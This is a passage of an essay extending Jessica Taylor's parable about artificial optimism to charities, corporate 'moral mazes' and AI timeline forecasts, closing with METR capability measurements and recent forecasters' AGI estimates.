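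That is sensible advice for a detective with little time, but it doesn't justify the original conclusion. A house can stay overvalued because nobody can make money by correcting the price. Similarly, the lies last partly because a lone detective can't profit from the truth, but that isn't evidence that they are good for the kingdom.

The reader who expected a crisis to bring down the gullible king would, as detective, wait until things got worse and then stage a coup. But the subjects would have to suffer the crisis first, and the new king would inherit the same vassals. Unless he could check their reports or stopped rewarding good news, they would have good reason to mislead him too.

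### Truth-telling as aggression

*Truth-telling is aggression in zero-sum frames* (Taylor, 2019), posted two months after the essay, helps explain why the detective will find it hard to act openly. Taylor considers people who assume that any unusual social plan must be directed against someone. Where lying is normal, telling the truth is unusual, so these people see it as an attack. People who don't think in zero-sum terms usually welcome the truth as a contribution to a common stock of information. Zero-sum thinkers can switch to this view in a natural emergency, but emergencies are rare. Taylor concludes that a group almost never moves from normal lying to normal truth-telling by default, so the change requires a special plan that involves unusual truth-telling.

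A commenter thought this was the wrong diagnosis and discussed two of Taylor's examples. In one, a waiter says he is embarrassed to work at his restaurant. There is such a waiter in *The Invention of Lying*, a film that opens in a world where everyone is completely frank, and *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* uses the scene to illustrate a view of politeness close to Taylor's. The commenter pointed out that an embarrassed waiter has no reason to admit it, because people would infer that he can't find a better job. A waiter who likes his job would gain by saying so, but the embarrassed one could say the same, and nobody would know whom to believe. So both keep quiet, though neither regards the truth as an attack.

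The other example is a person who finds their date unattractive. Saying so would save time, but if word got around, it would lower the date's standing and make the speaker known as willing to hurt others for their own convenience. The commenter took this as ordinary concern for reputation. The example also gives Taylor some support, since people who avoid a frank speaker for this reason are treating frankness as a kind of aggression.

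The waiter example suggests that the detective might get help from the vassal of the best region. That region loses resources when every region is praised, so its vassal would gain from the truth. He is also the least likely to be replaced, but like the contented waiter, he can't prove what he says. If the detective can measure conditions in every region by the same method and publish all the results at once, that vassal has a reason to support him, and the other vassals will find it harder to call the figures an attack on any one of them.

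## Charities, companies and AI research organizations

After the parable, Taylor relates it to the real world in a list of short points, including her claim about politeness and privacy. In other posts she wrote at more length about charity and AI research, two fields where favorable reports attract funding. Large companies work in a similar way, and the sociologist Robert Jackall had studied their managers decades earlier.

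### What donors can see

The king's difficulty arises whenever people pay for results that they don't experience themselves. A diner who gets a bad meal knows it and can eat elsewhere next time. A donor who pays for a village well usually hears about it from the charity that dug it, so a well that ran dry after a year can look as good as one that still works. The villagers know whether the well works, but the charity doesn't depend on them for money.

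A philanthropic grantmaker who used to run nonprofits describes the problem from the king's side. A company that fails its customers eventually runs out of money, he writes, while a nonprofit can continue indefinitely if it tells donors a compelling story. Charities very rarely close because their work did too little good. One exception is the Maternal Health Initiative, whose co-founders shut it down after deciding their program had brought little benefit. It had only three employees, and the founders thought the harm to staff would be a major barrier to closing a larger organization. Funders are also under little pressure. Kevin Starr of the Mulago Foundation says people in his position never get fired for lack of impact.

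The grantmaker cuts the figures in charities' stated goals by at least half in 95 per cent of cases. This protects him from disappointment but puts honest charities at a disadvantage. Suppose two charities will each feed 100 families, but one promises 200 and the other promises 100. If he halves both figures, he expects the first to feed 100 families and the honest one to feed only 50. Any charity he doesn't already trust therefore has to exaggerate to be judged correctly.

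The grantmaker partly avoids this by giving more credence to organizations that tell him bad news. He also says that leaders who close ineffective programs almost always improve their reputation among funders. Taylor's king, by contrast, punishes regions that seem to be doing badly. Yet charities seldom volunteer bad news to the grantmaker, who usually hears it from other funders or from friends. The charities may not know that he would reward candor, or they may doubt that the next funder would.

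### "Act of Charity"

Taylor's earlier dialogue "Act of Charity" is about donors who are less careful. A man, Carl, stops at a charity stall raising money for food in Africa and notices that its poster includes the words "It is all an act". The charity worker explains that the poster presents a slow agricultural problem as an immediate crisis because urgency makes people give. The charity does hand out cows, but its staff have calculated that this probably does more harm than good, since free cows undercut local cattle farmers. They continue because donors expect a charity to do such things.

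Carl is furious. The worker answers that other charities are just as fraudulent, and that Carl is angry only with the one that admits it. The worker argues that Carl is asking charities to lie to him, because he rewards lies he can't easily disprove and punishes confessions. Taylor later wrote that she mostly agreed with the worker, and that writing a dialogue meant she didn't have to defend everything in it.

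The worker's poster appeals to pity. A charity that raises money this way has to present the need as bleak but be hopeful about what it can do to help. Artificial optimism in charities is therefore mostly about whether the help works, and even a poster full of starving children can be too optimistic about that.

The worker goes too far in calling nearly all charities scams. A bad charity could fool Carl because he is ignorant, but his ignorance isn't evidence of how many charities are bad. The worker says the staff have visited the others and found them all fraudulent, but that evidence is fictional.

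Readers disagreed about whether such harsh criticism is wise. One doubted that anyone could build much better institutions before something like superintelligent AI transformed the world, and so would rather avoid making enemies than convince people how bad things are. Another asked why the same argument wouldn't rule out ever challenging the status quo. A third thought people need a blunt description of a problem before they can work together to solve it.

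The first reader has a point about tone, since an insulted charity may stop listening. But withholding the facts means that donors, like the ship's passenger, can't take silence as a good sign. This hurts sound charities as well as bad ones.

### Who checks the evaluators?

When Carl asks why the worker doesn't run a more effective charity, the worker replies that donors can't tell which charities are effective, and that the organizations claiming to evaluate them have largely become scams too. A reader asked Taylor whether she meant GiveWell, which recommends charities based on how much good it thinks each dollar does. She said her main point was general, because evaluators are no better able to resist these pressures than charities are. She also distrusted GiveWell in particular, partly because of private information. She later checked one item, a rumor about how an ex-employee had been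 treated, and that person told her it was untrue.

Another reader thought good evaluators were more likely to be crowded out than corrupted, because ineffective charities would set up their own evaluators once donors relied on evaluations. Homeopaths similarly began producing favorable reviews of research after doctors came to rely on such reviews. Either way, an evaluator helps only if donors can judge it, or if it publishes enough evidence for someone else to.

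Inspection can also change what inspectors see. Taylor quoted a development worker in West Africa who said he knew many families that hung up their donated mosquito nets only when the charity's inspectors were due, about every six months. If he was right, these families were putting up small Potemkin villages. His single account, from the comments under his own video, can't show how common the practice is. But it suggests that evaluators would learn more from surprise visits or malaria case counts than from scheduled counts of nets.

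Taylor also supported experiments with awards for completed work. Others pointed to Impact Purchase, which offered in 2015 to buy the credit for finished projects. A funder who pays afterward doesn't have to rely on promises. People could still exaggerate their results, but a finished project is easier to check than a plan. But somebody has to pay for the work in the meantime, which favors people who already have money.

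### Middle managers

Companies have customers, so bad news should reach them sooner, but it may still not reach the right person. In *Moral Mazes*, Jackall (1988) quotes a former vice-president who said that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". Jackall spent much of the 1980s studying managers, mainly at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. He found that in a large corporation "interpretations of performance, not necessarily performance itself" decide a manager's fate.

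One reason is that large organizations seldom keep track of who caused what. Jackall (2009), in *Moral Mazes Redux*, describes managers who "outrun their mistakes" by getting promoted before the damage appears. Suppose a plant manager saves $1 million a year by skipping repairs and moves up after two years. In the third year a machine fails, costing $5 million. The company is $3 million worse off, but the first manager's record includes only the savings, because the loss came under his successor. Nobody had to falsify the accounts, because they didn't cover the condition of the machines.

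The bosses Jackall describes are also less innocent than Taylor's king. A boss asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then keeps telling him he can do better until he has worked out all the details of a solution the boss already had in mind. Jackall says this spares the boss "guilty knowledge" of what the solution will involve. Better reports would not help a boss like this, because he benefits from not knowing. The Chinese leaders who told local officials to solve the grain shortages themselves may also have preferred not to know.

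Jackall's companies also come closer than Mao's China to having praise coalitions. Managers who have risen through the same divisions form cohorts with a shared outlook. When a member of one cohort reaches the top, he fills the senior posts with colleagues he feels comfortable with, and members of other cohorts become expendable (interview, Laroche and Jackall 2006). This resembles the middle of the parable, when rival alliances are still fighting. Jackall doesn't describe a final stage in which everyone praises everyone, perhaps because each change of leadership starts the contest again.

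He thinks the same habits help explain Enron, the energy company whose accounts hid huge liabilities until it collapsed. He says anyone with inside knowledge knew or should have known that something was wrong, but it took a young journalist, Bethany McLean, to point out that the numbers didn't add up. She was the kind of detective Taylor imagines, but she had the advantage of not working at Enron, so nobody there could deny her a promotion.

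The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz developed Jackall's ideas in a series of essays called "Immoral Mazes". He argues that so many capable people compete for so few senior posts that anyone who holds something back, such as time with family or a reluctance to mislead, loses to someone who doesn't. Contact with the product limits this pressure for workers at the bottom and, to some extent, people at the top, but managers in the middle deal mainly with other managers. He also believes that some powerful people instinctively oppose anything of value, though he admits that he hasn't found a way to explain this without sounding crazy. In Taylor's parable, the vassals' self-interest alone is enough to do great damage.

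### Small firms and founders

One reader objected that competition should destroy mazes. The reader argued that restaurants compete fiercely and have few pointless jobs, whereas Google and Microsoft can sustain office politics because patents and copyright protect their profits. Mowshowitz replied that he was criticizing competition among managers for promotion, and had never wanted companies to compete less. Another reader, who had worked in restaurants, suggested that they have less politics because they are small. Large restaurant chains would be a useful test of this, because they face the same competitors as small restaurants. If their head offices are full of politics, size is probably the more important factor.

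*Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* questions Mowshowitz's claim that mazes are spreading. Since the 1950s, Americans have become less likely to spend their whole career at one company, and start-ups have become more prominent, which should both make mazes easier to escape. A commenter answered that start-ups employ few people and that the biggest technology companies have all become mazes. Frequent job changes may even make things worse, because a manager can leave before anyone discovers his mistakes. The post's author accepted that both effects were plausible and could not say which was larger.

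Start-ups have fewer layers of management, but their investors can still play the role of king. Mowshowitz says that a start-up funded by venture capital is partly performing "doing business" for its investors. A small shop that pays its rent out of sales doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is doing well.

Companies still run by their founders are a more convincing exception. In the discussion of *Basically every company eventually becomes a moral maze*, a reader argued that a maze probably couldn't have carried out the turn toward the "metaverse" that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted. The post's author agreed that founders are something of an exception. A founder can ignore his managers' opinions of him but, as another reader pointed out, he still gets most of his information from them. He may therefore be as badly informed as any king while having more power to act on what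 he hears.

The readers were interested in founders because they wanted to predict how companies would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. If one company deploys AGI in a single step, the founder's beliefs about safety may matter most. One reader thought that if AGI arrives through many small changes to existing products, managers will have more influence, even if the founder is still in charge.

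### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Taylor posted "The AI Timelines Scam" on 11 July 2019, four days before "Why artificial optimism?". Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The post received 111 comments on LessWrong, almost four times as many as the later essay.

Taylor argued that people have a financial motive to say that AGI is near. A project that might succeed soon seems worth more money than one that might succeed in a century, so funders favor researchers who give early dates. She cited the Human Brain Project, which won very large sums from the European Union after its founder, Henry Markram, said that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. She also described an organization that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would help others build it sooner. She thought the most likely explanation was that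 the organization was lying.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces bold predictions in AI to the field's early days and attributes them partly to opportunism. But he also blames vague basic concepts and the difficulty of working with so many unknowns, which could mislead even honest researchers with no incentive to exaggerate.

Some readers objected to the word "scam" because it suggests fraud, and many forecasters believe what they say. Taylor's argument can hold even without fraud. Suppose ten researchers honestly disagree about when AGI will arrive, and donors fund only the three who expect it soonest. Those three can then afford to write and speak full-time, so the public will hear mostly early dates even though nobody has lied.

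The incentives can also point the other way. A scientist who predicts a breakthrough that doesn't come may look foolish for years, and AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s lost funding after their promises failed. A company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to say that dangerous AI is far off. Which way forecasts lean overall depends on the relative strength of all these pressures, and it isn't obvious which was strongest in 2019.

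Taylor anticipated the objection that she should discuss the technical arguments instead of people's motives. She replied that nobody can judge those arguments in isolation, because social pressures affect which papers people write, read and trust. This is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't come through interested parties, but it doesn't provide a better date.

### Optimism or doomsaying?

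An early date for AGI can be presented as good or bad news. A company that tells investors its systems will soon do the work of an engineer is reporting success in its own region, like a vassal who boasts about his harvest. A safety charity might give donors the same date as a warning that everyone is in danger unless someone pays for research, which is doomsaying in the parable's terms. Some AI companies do both, saying that the technology they are building could be disastrous and that they are the right people to build it.

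In Taylor's kingdom, the praise coalition keeps doomsaying within limits. Companies and charities have less reason to clash over forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They get their money from different people, and each can cite the other's forecast to support its own. A skeptic who says AGI is far off annoys both. This shared interest is the strongest reason to take Taylor's suspicion seriously.

### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

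Even so, a forecaster's motive can at most make the forecast worthless as evidence. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years. If honest experts would announce that it is coming in 80 per cent of the cases where it is, and in 20 per cent of the cases where it isn't, their announcement should raise her estimate to about 63 per cent. If they would announce it in every case because it pays, she learns nothing and should stay at 30 per cent. She should go lower only if she thinks experts are more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true.

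Outsiders also need evidence other than secrecy to judge whether an organization is honest. An honest organization would hide its reasons if it feared speeding up a dangerous technology, and a dishonest one would do the same to conceal that it had none.

That evidence has since come in, and AI has advanced very fast. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

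Forecasters have accordingly moved their dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reports that all its authors now think AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029.

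These forecasters have reputations to protect, so Taylor's warning applies to them too. METR's results are harder to dismiss because they measure whether a model completes tasks with checkable answers. The organization Taylor described had given itself until about 2039, a forecast that now looks cautious, whatever its motives.
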